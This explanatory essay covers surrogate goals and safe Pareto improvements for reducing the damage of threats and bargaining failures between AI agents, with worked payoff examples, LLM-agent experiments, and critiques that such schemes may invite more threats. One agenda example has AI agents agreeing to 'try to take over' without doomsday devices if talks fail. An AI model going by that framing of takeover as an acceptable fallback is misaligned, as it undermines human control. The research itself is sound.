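# Do surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements invite more threats or new bargaining failures?

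## How surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements are meant to work

A surrogate goal is a new goal that an agent adopts so that other parties aim their threats at it instead of at what the agent originally cared about. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) generalises this idea to any change in how the parties to a dispute bargain that leaves none of them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The change is "safe" because the parties can be sure of this without knowing how the bargaining would otherwise have gone. Economists usually also require a Pareto improvement to leave at least one party better off, but this definition does not. Both proposals belong to a small literature on conflict between parties that can bind themselves in advance. Much of it has future AI systems in mind, since software may be able to bind itself more reliably than people can. Supporters hope to remove the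 damage from conflict without changing how the parties divide what they are fighting over, but critics doubt that the parties would keep bargaining as they did before.

### Alice and the platinum sphere

Baumann's 2017 blog post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gave the idea its standard example. Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays him. To guard against this, Alice changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If U is her old utility function (a numerical score for how good each outcome is to her), she now acts on U + V, where V is a large penalty if the sphere exists. Bob, who wants his threat to be effective, should now threaten to make the sphere instead. If Alice refuses to pay and Bob carries out the threat, the sphere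 exists but Alice is still alive.

Bob is the threatener and Alice is the target. His threat against her life is the original threat, and his threat to make the sphere is a surrogate threat.

The surrogate goal does not stop Alice from paying Bob. She now considers the sphere horrendous, and Baumann wanted her to respond to threats just as she did before the change. Bob may therefore still get her money, and a malicious agent could still become powerful through extortion. Baumann proposed the surrogate goal only to reduce the harm from threats that are carried out, and thought it could be combined with any other defence. It therefore helps only when bargaining fails. If Alice always paid, Bob would never carry out a threat, and the surrogate goal would not spare her any harm.

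The surrogate goal concerns a platinum sphere because spheres of that size do not occur naturally, so Alice can live as before unless somebody threatens her. Baumann preferred a dormant version, in which Alice minds the sphere only if somebody makes it to carry out a threat. That version requires a way to tell threats from ordinary trade, which is quite difficult. The new goal should also be unrelated to the old one. If Alice had chosen "prevent murder", a single death threat would have hit both goals. Even with unrelated goals, Bob might threaten both to raise the stakes, so Baumann suggested a penalty that grows with the size of the sphere. Bob could then make a bigger threat by promising a bigger sphere, without threatening Alice's life. Alice's relatives also want her to live, so if she alone dreads the sphere, Bob may prefer to threaten her life because that puts pressure on the whole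 family.

Bob's beliefs about Alice's goals matter more than her actual goals. If he thinks her announcement is a ruse, he will threaten her life and she will respond just as they would have without it, because she still values her life, so she is no worse off. Persuading him is awkward because once Alice really dreads the sphere, she has every reason to keep quiet about it. It is therefore easier to publicise the change before making it. People also cannot easily rewrite their own desires. Baumann thought surrogate goals were more realistic for AI systems, whose designers could build one in from the start and whose adversaries might check it by running faithful simulations. The change should also be close to threatener-neutral, meaning that it makes threats against Alice neither more nor less attractive to make.

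### The Demand Game

The story of Alice and Bob leaves a good deal to intuition, above all the claim that she will concede exactly as often as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, gave a formal treatment built around delegation. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert in which geologists have found oil. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and it can do either with an army or without one. An army that demands is an invasion force, while an army that refrains guards the country's existing borders. An unarmed demand means sending only the country's leader. These are the payoffs, with Aliceland's first in each cell:

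| Aliceland ↓ / Bobbesia → | Demand, armed | Refrain, armed | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country that finds its neighbour unarmed can invade it, which gives the invader a payoff of 5 and the neighbour −5. As a result, either armed strategy gives a country a higher payoff than either unarmed one, whatever the other country does. The armed strategies therefore strictly dominate the unarmed ones, which leaves only the top left quarter of the table. In that quarter, each country prefers to demand while the other refrains. If both demand, they go to war and each gets −3.

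Each country's parliament appoints a commission to play this game for it, because it trusts the commission's judgement above its own. The default instruction is to do whatever is best for the country. The parliaments cannot predict how the commissions will act on it. Even two brilliant commissions may both demand, since nothing in the game determines which of them should give way.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's remedy has two parts. The parliaments tell the commissions to choose only between the two unarmed strategies. They also tell them to treat a clash of unarmed demands as though it were the war, scoring it at −3 each. (A parliament could do this by paying its commissioners on that scale.) The commissions then face a harmless copy of the original contest:

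| What would have happened by default | Countries' payoffs | What happens in the copy | Commissions' scores | Countries' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand: war | −3, −3 | Both leaders demand, no war | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

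The copy looks the same to the commissions as the armed contest, so they should make the same demands in it. The countries' own payoffs differ only in the first row, where the war is replaced by an outcome with two leaders and no armies, worth 1 to each side.

The armed contest has one symmetric equilibrium, in which each country demands with probability 1/4. War then breaks out one time in sixteen, and each country's average payoff is 0.75. The same behaviour in the copy gives each an average of 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer did not base their argument on this equilibrium, since most real disputes lack such symmetry, but it shows where the gain comes from.

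The false score of −3 is essential because it keeps the commissions' demands the same as when a clash meant war. Suppose the parliaments had disarmed the commissions and let them score an unarmed clash at its true value of 1. Demanding would then score higher than refraining whatever the other side did (1 against 0 if it demanded, 2 against 1 if it refrained). Both commissions would demand every time, and each country would get 1. A country that would otherwise have won the desert by default, for a payoff of 2, would be worse off. Much of the later dispute is about whether parties who know that a clash is harmless will go on bargaining as though it were not.

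### What makes the improvement safe

The formal definition compares two games outcome by outcome. Write Γ for the original game and Γˢ for the game that the parties tell their representatives to play, and let Π(Γ) and Π(Γˢ) be the outcomes that the representatives reach in each. Then Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where u lists the payoffs of the original parties and the inequality holds for every one of them. The SPI is strict if, in addition, at least one party has some chance of ending up better off. The harmless copy is therefore a strict SPI on the Demand Game as long as war had some chance of happening by default.

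A more familiar approach would be to estimate how the default is likely to turn out, then agree on something better on average for everyone. If the parliaments knew that each could expect 0.75 from the default, they could agree on any lottery over peaceful outcomes that gave both a higher expected payoff. Oesterheld and Conitzer set this approach aside because the parties delegate when they cannot, or do not want to, analyse the game themselves, and because game theory has no generally accepted method for predicting which of several equilibria competent players will reach. The parties may then be unable to assign any probabilities to the default outcomes, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore looked only for changes that no party could regret, whatever the default would have been.

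That caution rules out some agreements that would benefit both sides on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer described a game in which the representatives might end up with payoffs of 4 and 0 half the time and 0 and 4 the other half, so each side averages 2. Both sides would do better on average if they agreed to take 3 each, but no SPI can achieve this, because whichever side was going to get 4 would be worse off. An SPI can improve outcomes that are bad for everyone, but it has to leave efficient outcomes as they are, even lopsided ones.

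Filling in the second table requires two assumptions, though no probabilities. The assumptions let us infer how the representatives will play the copy from how they would have played the original.

The first assumption is that representatives never play a strictly dominated strategy, and that removing such strategies from a game does not change how they play the rest of it. This lets the parliaments ignore the unarmed options when they think about the default. Most of game theory makes the same assumption. It becomes implausible if the representatives can make binding commitments of their own or meet repeatedly, and Oesterheld and Conitzer excluded both cases.

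The second assumption is that, once dominated strategies are removed, representatives play games of identical structure identically. Two games have identical structure (they are "isomorphic") if renaming the strategies and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one into the other. The armed contest and the unarmed copy are isomorphic because they have the same payoff numbers under different strategy names. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that the two assumptions are compatible by imagining a representative with a book that lists one recommended move for each game structure. The representative removes the dominated strategies from any new game, looks up the structure that remains and plays the recommended move. It would therefore demand in the copy exactly when it would have demanded in the original.

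Thomas Schelling's work on focal points showed that people coordinate with the help of labels and context, which the payoff table leaves out, so a commission might well treat "send the army" and "send the leader" differently even if their payoffs were identical. Oesterheld and Conitzer replied that any context that matters should go into the description of the game, and then assumed that there was none. This is a big assumption to make about people, but a smaller one for software agents whose designers have built them to respond to payoffs alone.

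An SPI is thus safe relative to a stated class of bargaining behaviour, which in the Demand Game means any behaviour that satisfies the two assumptions. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) treats SPIs more broadly, as any transformation of the parties' strategies that necessarily leaves all of them better off, whether or not it works by giving representatives a new game. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives the example of simulated conflict, in which the parties bargain as they otherwise would but, if the talks fail, honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

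### Conditional commitments, mutual and unilateral

A parliament that disarmed on its own would invite an invasion and a loss of 5. Each country's instruction therefore has to depend on the other's. A binding instruction whose effect depends on what the other party has committed to is called a conditional commitment.

The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players act through programs that can read each other's code. If both submit a program that cooperates when the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise, both cooperate, and neither could gain by submitting a different program.

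In the Demand Game, the matching instruction is to play the harmless copy if the other side has given the same instruction, and otherwise to make the armed demand. A country that tried to cheat would meet an army, and its best reply would be to arm and give up the desert, for a payoff of 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved more generally that any SPI can be brought about by a set of instructions that no party can gain by abandoning alone, provided the default gives each party at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. The theorem does not show whether the parties would settle on those instructions, since many other sets may be just as stable.

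All this assumes that the parties can see each other's instructions and that the instructions are binding. Oesterheld and Conitzer mentioned human agents bound by contracts that refer to one another, and smart contracts, which are publicly verifiable programs that run on a blockchain. DiGiovanni had in mind AI systems that deploy subagents bound by instructions that others can audit.

The Demand Game's SPI is mutual, because both countries have to change their instructions. In a unilateral SPI, only one party changes its instructions, and the others pursue their own goals with all their options still available. Surrogate goals like Alice's are unilateral, because Bob doesn't have to sign anything and only has to respond to what he sees.

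Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrated the unilateral case with two robots and their owners. Each robot picks one of two projects. The robots are more effective on the same project, but the owners disagree about which one. Robot 2 also manages a resource that both robots need. It can guard the resource closely, which slows both robots down, or leave access open. Robot 1 can use the resource honestly or steal from it. By default, Robot 1 steals because its owner gains from theft whatever Robot 2 does, so Robot 2 guards the resource.

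The first owner could simply forbid theft, and Robot 2 would no longer need to guard anything. But this would also change what the first owner gains from each project, and the second owner might fear that the choice of project would shift against them. To prevent that, the first owner also gives Robot 1 substitute values, which serve the same purpose as the false score for war in the desert. Robot 1 scores honest work under open access as its owner would have scored theft under guard: 4 if both robots choose the first project, 2 if both choose the second, and 1 if they split. The contest over projects keeps its old structure, and each outcome is at least as good for both owners as the one it replaces.

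A party that can commit when others cannot could force its terms on them instead of protecting them. For example, the first owner could order Robot 1 to work honestly on the first project whatever happens, and leave Robot 2 to make the best of it. Oesterheld and Conitzer's reply is that people often punish those who force bad terms on them. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Standard theory predicts that the second player will accept next to nothing, but in experiments people often end up with an equal split. A party that expects to bargain again has reason to build a reputation for resisting coercion, whereas a reputation for accepting SPIs can only help it.

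### Origins and the two worries

Caspar Oesterheld first proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. He was then at the Center, a research group that studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems. Baumann coined the name in a post the following year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, independently considered a similar device but rejected it, because an agent that had adopted an aversion to platinum spheres would have a motive to shift that aversion to something else in turn. Baumann replied that the agent could commit itself against further changes, and did not think the problem insurmountable. Oesterheld and Conitzer presented a short version of the formal theory at a conference in 2021, using a payoff of −5 for war instead of −3, and published the full version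 in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* in October 2022.

One worry about the idea is that it will bring more threats, or harsher ones. Killing Alice is a crime and making a platinum sphere is not, as Baumann noted, so Bob may make threats he would otherwise have thought too risky. Another is that when both sides have made conflict harmless, each may demand more than it would if war were possible. DiGiovanni listed this as one reason parties might refuse to take part in an SPI that would benefit them all.

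The other worry is that the parties will disagree about which SPI to use. Aliceland and Bobbesia may agree that war is the worst outcome, but one substitute for it may favour Aliceland and another Bobbesia. If each country makes its commitment conditional on the version it prefers, the two conditions don't match, both instructions default to the armed demand, and the countries go to war.

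## The case that bargaining stays the same and only the damage shrinks

Defenders answer the worry about extra threats and harder bargaining by looking at each side's incentives to act differently. If the target concedes exactly as often as before, and carrying out a threat hurts the threatener exactly as much, the threatener has no new reason to make threats or ask for more. The only change is how much harm the target suffers when it refuses.

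*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a business owner who has handed some decisions to an AI agent. A rival threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking the business unless it leaves the local market. The agent has the surrogate goal of preventing the rival from burning $100, and it minds that exactly as much as the adverts. If the rival threatens to burn the money instead, it is as likely as before to get the market, and it still loses $100 if the agent refuses.

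As in the Demand Game, nobody has to predict how the dispute would otherwise have gone. Paying the rival to stay away would require that prediction, and the two sides would also have to agree on a price. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Oesterheld illustrated this with a dispute over $20 in which one side offers $5 to settle and the other holds out for $18.

### The same odds with smaller stakes

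The argument also covers disputes in which both sides bind themselves. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies it to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants to drive straight while the other swerves. If both drivers expect to win, neither will accept a compromise halfway between winning and losing. Even a driver who expects to lose has a reason to claim otherwise.

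Their SPI has the drivers play a symbolic version first. Each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and a binding agreement turns the two answers into real actions and payments. In this version of Chicken the second driver can also concede outright, which is worth 8 to the first driver and nothing to the second. The second driver would never do so unprompted, since swerving always pays more. Under the agreement, however, the second driver concedes and the first shares the proceeds, which leaves both at least as well off as before:

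| What the drivers write | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. In the original game, a driver who dares instead of swerving gains 2 if the other swerves and loses 10 if the other dares. Under the SPI, the driver gains 1 or loses 5. Because the gain and the loss have both halved, daring is still worthwhile only if the other driver dares less than one time in six, so the milder crash does not make drivers bolder here. Sauerberg and Oesterheld expect the drivers to play both versions alike, as with the Demand Game and its copy.

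These are the drivers' real payoffs, so nobody has to treat a harmless clash as if it were harmful. But a clash still does damage. To bring the payoff from two dares to −2, the agreement has to make the drivers actually crash in 5 out of 12 such cases and swerve in the rest. The Demand Game's SPI and surrogate goals can remove the damage entirely, but only if the representatives keep treating something harmless as a disaster.

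### Why Baumann aimed for neutrality

Baumann wanted surrogate goals to be threatener-neutral because he saw drawbacks both in changes to an agent's goals that make threats against it more attractive (threatener-friendly) and in changes that make them less attractive (threatener-hostile).

A hostile change, such as a vow never to pay, could bring about the harm that the surrogate goal was supposed to prevent, even though a target might be expected to prefer it. A threatener who loses out from such vows has a reason to punish them, so that targets stop making them. To deter Alice from changing her goals, Bob has to threaten something she cares about while she is still deciding. At that point she cares about her life and not about platinum spheres, so the threat would be against her life.

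Baumann did not think this settled the matter, and thought a firm commitment never to give in might still be valuable. Punishing a target harms the threatener too, so it makes most sense for a threatener who expects to face many targets. He suggested adopting the surrogate goal first and considering tougher measures afterwards, so that any punishment for those measures would be directed at the surrogate goal.

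In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld gave a related reason for leaving the other side no worse off. If one party rushes to commit its AI never to give in to threats, the other has a reason to rush to commit to ignoring or punishing such commitments. Both then try to bind themselves as early as possible, when they know least. A change that leaves the threatener no worse off gives it no reason to join this race. Surrogate goals do not harm the other player, and Oesterheld and colleagues count this as an advantage over a policy of never giving in for that reason.

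Baumann objects to threatener-friendly changes because they help extortionists gain resources, and extortion destroys value overall, so most agents lose on average if there is more of it.

But neutrality is hard to achieve and maintain. Better mining technology could make platinum spheres cheap, while heavy demand for platinum elsewhere could make them almost impossible to produce. The cost also differs between threateners. Baumann therefore wanted a surrogate goal that becomes easier or harder to threaten along with the original one. He suggested that an agent might use a "surrogate goal function", which picks a suitable surrogate goal for each situation. Burning money meets this standard fairly well, since the rival spends the same $100 either way. But adverts, unlike burning money, might also bring a lawsuit or damage the rival's reputation, so carrying out the two threats may not be equally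 bad for the rival.

### Concession equivalence

Even under perfect neutrality, the rival may still run the adverts, because burning money works exactly as well and costs exactly as much, which leaves no reason to prefer it. One remedy Oesterheld and colleagues mention is to make the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. But some threateners may overlook the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence. They would still threaten what the owner cares about, and the agent would now respond differently from how the owner wanted.

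The other remedy is to make the surrogate threat slightly more attractive to the threatener. DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk includes this in a definition. Suppose a surrogate threat and an original threat are equally credible and back the same demand, but carrying out the original would be α times as bad for the threatener. The target's policy is α-concession-equivalent if the target is equally likely to concede to either threat, whatever the demand. If α is only just above 1, DiGiovanni simply calls the policy concession-equivalent. A target can follow such a policy without broadly changing its preferences, so it does not strictly need a surrogate goal.

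For example, suppose that carrying out the surrogate threat means burning $10,000, and that α is 1.1. The agent then responds as it would to a threat of $11,000 in hostile adverts. Suppose also that:

- leaving the market would cost the business $30,000 and gain the rival the same amount;
- the adverts would do $50,000 of damage;
- the agent gives in only 60 percent of the time, to discourage extortion;
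- the rival always carries out its threat if the agent refuses.

The two threats then compare as follows:

| | Adverts (original threat) | Burning money (surrogate threat) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the rival if carried out | $11,000 | $10,000 |
| Chance that the agent gives in | 60% | 60% |
| Rival's average gain | $13,600 | $14,000 |
| Business's average loss | $38,000 | $18,000 |

The rival does $400 better on average by threatening to burn money, so it should choose that threat. The business still loses the market as often as before, but it saves an average of $20,000 because the adverts never run.

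If α were 1, the rival would be indifferent between burning money and spending it on adverts. If α were 0.9, burning $10,000 would impress the agent only as much as $9,000 of adverts, so the rival would choose the adverts and the surrogate goal would achieve nothing. If α were 2, burning $10,000 would work as well as $20,000 of adverts. The rival would certainly switch, but it could also apply the same pressure much more cheaply, so some threats would become worth making. The target therefore wants α slightly above 1, which in Baumann's terms is a slightly threatener-friendly policy.

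How far above 1 depends on what the parties know and believe. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann thought an infinitesimal concession would be enough if neither side had private information. If the threatener knows things about its own costs that the target doesn't, the target has to give up some bargaining power to make deflection likely. Baumann (2019) modelled this trade-off in *Surrogate goals and private information*.

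The threatener may also doubt that the target will take the surrogate threat as seriously as the original one. The agenda sets α above 1 in such cases to compensate the threatener for this risk. In the example, the rival's $400 advantage disappears if it expects the agent to give in to the surrogate threat 59 percent of the time instead of 60. If α were 2, the surrogate threat would remain the better choice until that expectation fell to 50 percent. So a target can keep α very close to 1 only if threateners trust its policy almost completely.

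DiGiovanni argues that with α just above 1, any threats that are carried out do less harm to both parties, and neither has an incentive to change how much it demands. The one exception, according to the agenda, is that the threatener may raise its demands very slightly, in proportion to what it saves by carrying out the surrogate threat instead of the original one. DiGiovanni therefore presents the surrogate goal as an approximate SPI.

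### Demand preservation

Concession equivalence concerns how the target responds to threats. The agenda has another term, demand preservation, for the requirement that an SPI leave everyone's demands alone. Let pᵢ be the program, or set of binding instructions, that party i would otherwise have used, and let d(pᵢ) be the demands it makes. An SPI turns all the parties' programs, written together as **p**, into new ones, and f(**p**)ᵢ is the new program for party i. The arrangement is demand-preserving if

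d(f(**p**)ᵢ) = d(pᵢ) for every party i.

DiGiovanni describes this as a working definition. In the agenda's example, two agents negotiate over the values of an AI successor. Agent A demands a 50 percent share, while agent B demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Since the demands are incompatible, the device goes off. Under the SPI, both agents make the same demands, so the talks still fail. But they have agreed in advance that if this happens, each will try to take over without using any doomsday device, which makes the failure less destructive but no less likely.

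This is the basis for the claim that SPIs leave bargaining power unchanged and the view that they are less likely to backfire than efforts to make an agent tougher or softer. A tougher agent's higher demands are more likely to clash with the other side's, while others can exploit a softer agent's lower demands.

Both dangers appear in the Demand Game, where war breaks out one time in sixteen in the symmetric equilibrium. If Aliceland toughened its commission so that it always demanded, and Bobbesia kept demanding one time in four, war would break out one time in four. If Aliceland instead softened its commission so that it never demanded, there would be no war, but once Bobbesia noticed, it could demand every time and always take the desert. The harmless copy avoids both problems as long as each country keeps demanding one time in four.

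### What "all else equal" leaves out

The agenda claims only that SPIs of this kind avoid the two dangers "all else equal". DiGiovanni explains that this phrase sets aside whether expecting SPIs to be available shifts bargaining power. The argument takes as given the programs that the parties would use without the SPI, and compares the demands those programs make with the demands the parties make once they apply the SPI.

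Demand preservation cannot rule out an agent raising its demand before it applies the SPI. Suppose agent A would have demanded 50 percent in a world without SPIs. Because it expects failed talks will no longer end in disaster, it writes a program that demands 60 percent and then applies the SPI to that program. The program demands 60 percent both before and after the SPI is applied, so it meets the definition of demand preservation even though A has become more aggressive.

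Concession equivalence has the same limitation. It compares the target's responses to two kinds of threat, but doesn't compare them with how the target would have responded without a surrogate goal. An owner who replaced the agent with a more stubborn one could still satisfy the definition, provided the new agent was equally stubborn about adverts and burnt money. The rival would be worse off, and might reasonably refuse to aim at the surrogate goal. DiGiovanni's argument for concession equivalence excludes this case by "holding all else fixed". Oesterheld accepted in the AXRP interview that an agent's bargaining strategy must not depend on the existence of SPIs, and that this makes surrogate goals very difficult to use in some settings.

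## The case that cheaper threats mean more threats

The argument from unchanged incentives applies to people who would have made a threat anyway. They have a reason to aim at the surrogate goal and hardly any reason to demand more. But other people would have made no threat because it was too dangerous or expensive. If a surrogate threat is less dangerous or expensive to carry out than an original one, some of them will now find threatening worthwhile. The target will then face additional threats and will sometimes give in to them. Enough of these losses would cancel the benefit of making refused threats harmless.

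### When a threat pays

Suppose a robber is thinking of threatening a merchant for goods worth R to each of them. The merchant gives in with probability q. If the merchant refuses, the robber carries out the threat with probability e, at a cost of c in effort, danger and likely punishment. On average, the threat pays if

qR > (1 − q)ec,

which means that q has to be above ec/(R + ec).

Suppose R is 10 and e is 0.5. Shooting the merchant lowers the robber's payoff by 40, mostly because of the punishment for murder. The merchant then adopts a surrogate goal and dreads being hit by a toy gun exactly as much as being shot. Firing a toy gun lowers the robber's payoff by only 4.

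| | Real gun | Toy gun |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of carrying out the threat | 40 | 4 |
| Chance of concession above which the threat pays | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Robber's average gain if the merchant gives in half the time | −5 | 4 |

A merchant who gives in half the time used to be a bad target and is now a good one. Nobody gets shot, but each new robbery costs the merchant 5 on average. This surrogate goal is therefore not an SPI, since the robber would have stayed at home without it.

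Robbers may also be more likely to carry out a threat when doing so is less bad for them, since someone who would hesitate to shoot a merchant may not hesitate to fire a toy. If they always follow through, e is 1 and the threat is worth making once the chance of concession is above 2/7, which is higher than 1/6 but still far below 2/3. A merchant who takes threats more seriously when robbers are sure to carry them out will also give in more often, which makes robbery even more profitable.

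The problem mainly affects unilateral surrogate goals. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's desert dispute, both parliaments tell their commissions to treat a harmless clash as a war, so making a demand is as risky for each commission as it was before. The robber has accepted no such instruction and considers only the real downsides of using the toy gun.

### Toy guns at the price of real ones

One fix is for the merchant to take a toy gun seriously only if firing it would hurt the robber almost as much as firing a real one. For example, the robber might have to leave a deposit of 35 with someone who will destroy it if he fires. Firing the toy already loses him 4, so his total loss would be 39. He then gains on average from threatening with the toy if the chance of concession is above 66.1 percent, compared with 66.7 percent for a real gun, so the toy attracts almost no new robbers. A robber who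 expects the merchant to give in 80 percent of the time gains 4.1 on average with the toy and 4.0 with the real gun, so he should use the toy.

Burning money is a convenient surrogate threat because the target can decide how much the threatener must be ready to burn. In the tests that Oesterheld and colleagues ran on language models, each scenario gives the same dollar figure for both kinds of threat. In one, a fraudulent company tries to make a restaurant owner buy an entry in its business directory by threatening either to spend a certain sum on spreading damaging rumours or to burn the same sum. The scenarios therefore assume that both threats cost the threatener the same, but a real target would have to work out the right figure itself.

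Some SPIs also require deliberate waste. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a game in which no SPI of the kind they study exists unless the players can commit to burning some of their payoffs. Any such SPI has to help the first player while leaving the second player's payoffs exactly as they were, so an outcome worth 4 to the first player and 0 to the second has to become worth more to the first and still nothing to the second. In the SPI they construct, the players agree to replace that outcome with one worth 5 to each of them, and the second player destroys its 5. If the second player kept the 5, some of its strategies would yield more than before and it might play differently.

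The robber's deposit serves the same purpose, because it keeps the robber's incentives unchanged. But unlike Sauerberg and Oesterheld's players, who sign a joint, binding agreement, the robber signs nothing and would like the deposit to look more expensive than it is. The merchant therefore has to check that the robber owns the money and would mind losing it.

### Threats with no original to match

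Concession equivalence already includes a form of cost matching, because the target treats a surrogate threat like an original threat that costs α times as much. This works well for adverts, because a rival can spend almost any sum on them, so every sum of burnt money has a matching original threat. But if α is 1.1, a toy gun that costs 4 to fire corresponds to a death threat that costs 4.4 to carry out, and no robber can shoot a merchant for so little. The merchant therefore has to imagine how often they would give in to such a threat if it existed.

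A merchant who thinks only about the danger would give in to a cheap death threat as often as to any other credible one. That satisfies the definition but still attracts all the new robbers. A merchant who also wants to discourage robbery would be firmer with cheap threats. In the example, a threat that costs 40 is profitable only if the merchant gives in more than two thirds of the time. For a threat that costs 4.4, the limit is 18 percent. If the merchant keeps to such limits for original threats, applying the same policy to toy guns leaves robbers with almost nothing to gain. So concession equivalence is enough only if the policy the target copies was already suited to cheap threats, and a target that has faced only expensive ones may have no such policy. A simple safeguard is to ignore any surrogate threat that costs less than the cheapest original threat.

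That safeguard fails against people who could not have made an original threat at any price. Someone on another continent cannot shoot the merchant but can burn money from home, and so can a rival whose adverts no newspaper would print. A deposit of 35 does not stop them if they have the money. The merchant would have to work out what an original threat would have cost each person, and ignore anyone who could not have made one.

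The argument for concession equivalence does not cover these newcomers. In the 2026 agenda from CLR (the Center on Long-Term Risk), the threatener targets the surrogate goal whenever it would lose less by carrying out that threat than by carrying out the default threat. This assumes that there was a default threat, and the agenda does not compare either threat with making no threat.

One of the methods Oesterheld and colleagues tested has the same gap. A language model first decides whether it faces a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrites the threat as the one the threatener would otherwise have made, then responds to the rewritten version in a fresh context that does not mention surrogate goals. If the threatener could not have made any other threat, the correct rewrite would contain no threat. The method would need an extra step to check for this.

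### Changing costs and shared goals

Even if Alice starts with the right price, better mining could make platinum cheap and cause the fall from 40 to 4 without any mistake on her part. Baumann considered a surrogate goal that varies with the situation, and also an indirect one, where Alice would announce that she cares about whichever surrogate goal she would choose if she could work out all the details. But Bob cannot threaten a goal that nobody has identified, so he may go back to threatening her life. Baumann speculated that such a goal might have to favor threateners more in other ways to make up for being vague. He also thought it conceivable that threateners would tell future targets how best to set up their surrogate goals, presumably in return for slightly friendlier terms.

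Surrogate goals are harder to choose when many agents adopt them. If Alice's relatives choose surrogate goals unrelated to hers, Bob still has a reason to threaten her life. But if agents with different interests choose the same surrogate goal, a threat meant for one of them will also threaten the others.

Suppose ten merchants all dread the burning of money, no matter who burns it or why. A robber can threaten all ten with a single bonfire that costs 40. With the same numbers as before, the threat is profitable once each merchant's chance of giving in is above about one fifth, even if the robber lights the fire half the time whenever any merchant refuses. Against one merchant alone, that chance had to be above two thirds. Each merchant had matched the cost correctly, but because one fire threatens all ten, the robber's cost per merchant is lower. The merchants could avoid this if each cared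 only about money that the robber burns against that merchant alone.

Baumann's general solution is an "isometric mapping", which assigns surrogate goals so that they are as far apart as the original goals were. Alice and her relatives would get similar surrogate goals, while strangers would get different ones. But surrogate goals are arbitrary by design, so agents that cannot communicate have little to guide them to the same mapping. An agent may also want to depart from the mapping. It might pick a rarer goal so that fewer threats hit it, or a more common one if the agents who share it are powerful enough to prohibit threats altogether. Baumann could not predict the outcome without a better understanding of threats among many agents.

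### Credibility against non-interference

A target may also have to make surrogate threats easier to make because threateners doubt that it cares about the surrogate goal. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* pointed out that people learn what others value mainly by watching what they do. Bob can see that Alice values her life because she goes to some trouble to stay alive. But a good surrogate goal should not make her waste effort on it when nobody is threatening her, so Bob never sees her do anything about platinum spheres.

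The same applies to an AI agent that cares about money being burnt. Oesterheld and colleagues do not want the agent to campaign against art installations that burn banknotes. But such a campaign would be good evidence for a rival who doubted that the agent really cared. Baumann thought an agent might devote a few resources to its surrogate goal to make it credible, though this would reduce the benefit. He hoped designers could avoid the problem by making an AI system's goals transparent to everyone.

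If neither works, the target can still attract a doubtful threatener by offering a discount. Take a robber who expects the merchant to give in to a real gun 80 percent of the time, for an average gain of 4:

- If the robber expects the merchant to give in to a toy gun only 70 percent of the time, the toy is the better choice only if firing it costs less than 20.
- At 60 percent, it has to cost less than 10.
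- At 40 percent or below, even a free toy gun gives the robber no reason to switch.

Robbers who trust the merchant get the discount too. For them, a toy gun that costs 20 is worth using if the chance that the merchant concedes is above one half. If it costs 10, the chance only has to be above one third. So the less some robbers trust the merchant, the larger the discount the merchant has to offer, and the more that discount encourages the other robbers to make threats.

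Uncertainty about how easy the surrogate goal is to exploit can be just as expensive. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, gave each goal a single number for its vulnerability. The number covers how much the target cares about the goal, how costly the threat is to carry out and how other people would punish it. The threatener can only estimate these numbers, and chooses the surrogate goal if

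E[U(Xₛ)] > E[U(Xₒ)],

where Xₛ and Xₒ are the estimated vulnerabilities of the surrogate goal and the original goal, U is the threatener's utility from threatening a goal of that vulnerability, and E stands for the average.

In Baumann's examples, the estimates follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), which suits quantities that are the product of many separate factors. Suppose the threatener knows the vulnerability of the original goal exactly, while the logarithm of the surrogate goal's vulnerability has a standard deviation of 1. Baumann's inequalities then give the following break-even points:

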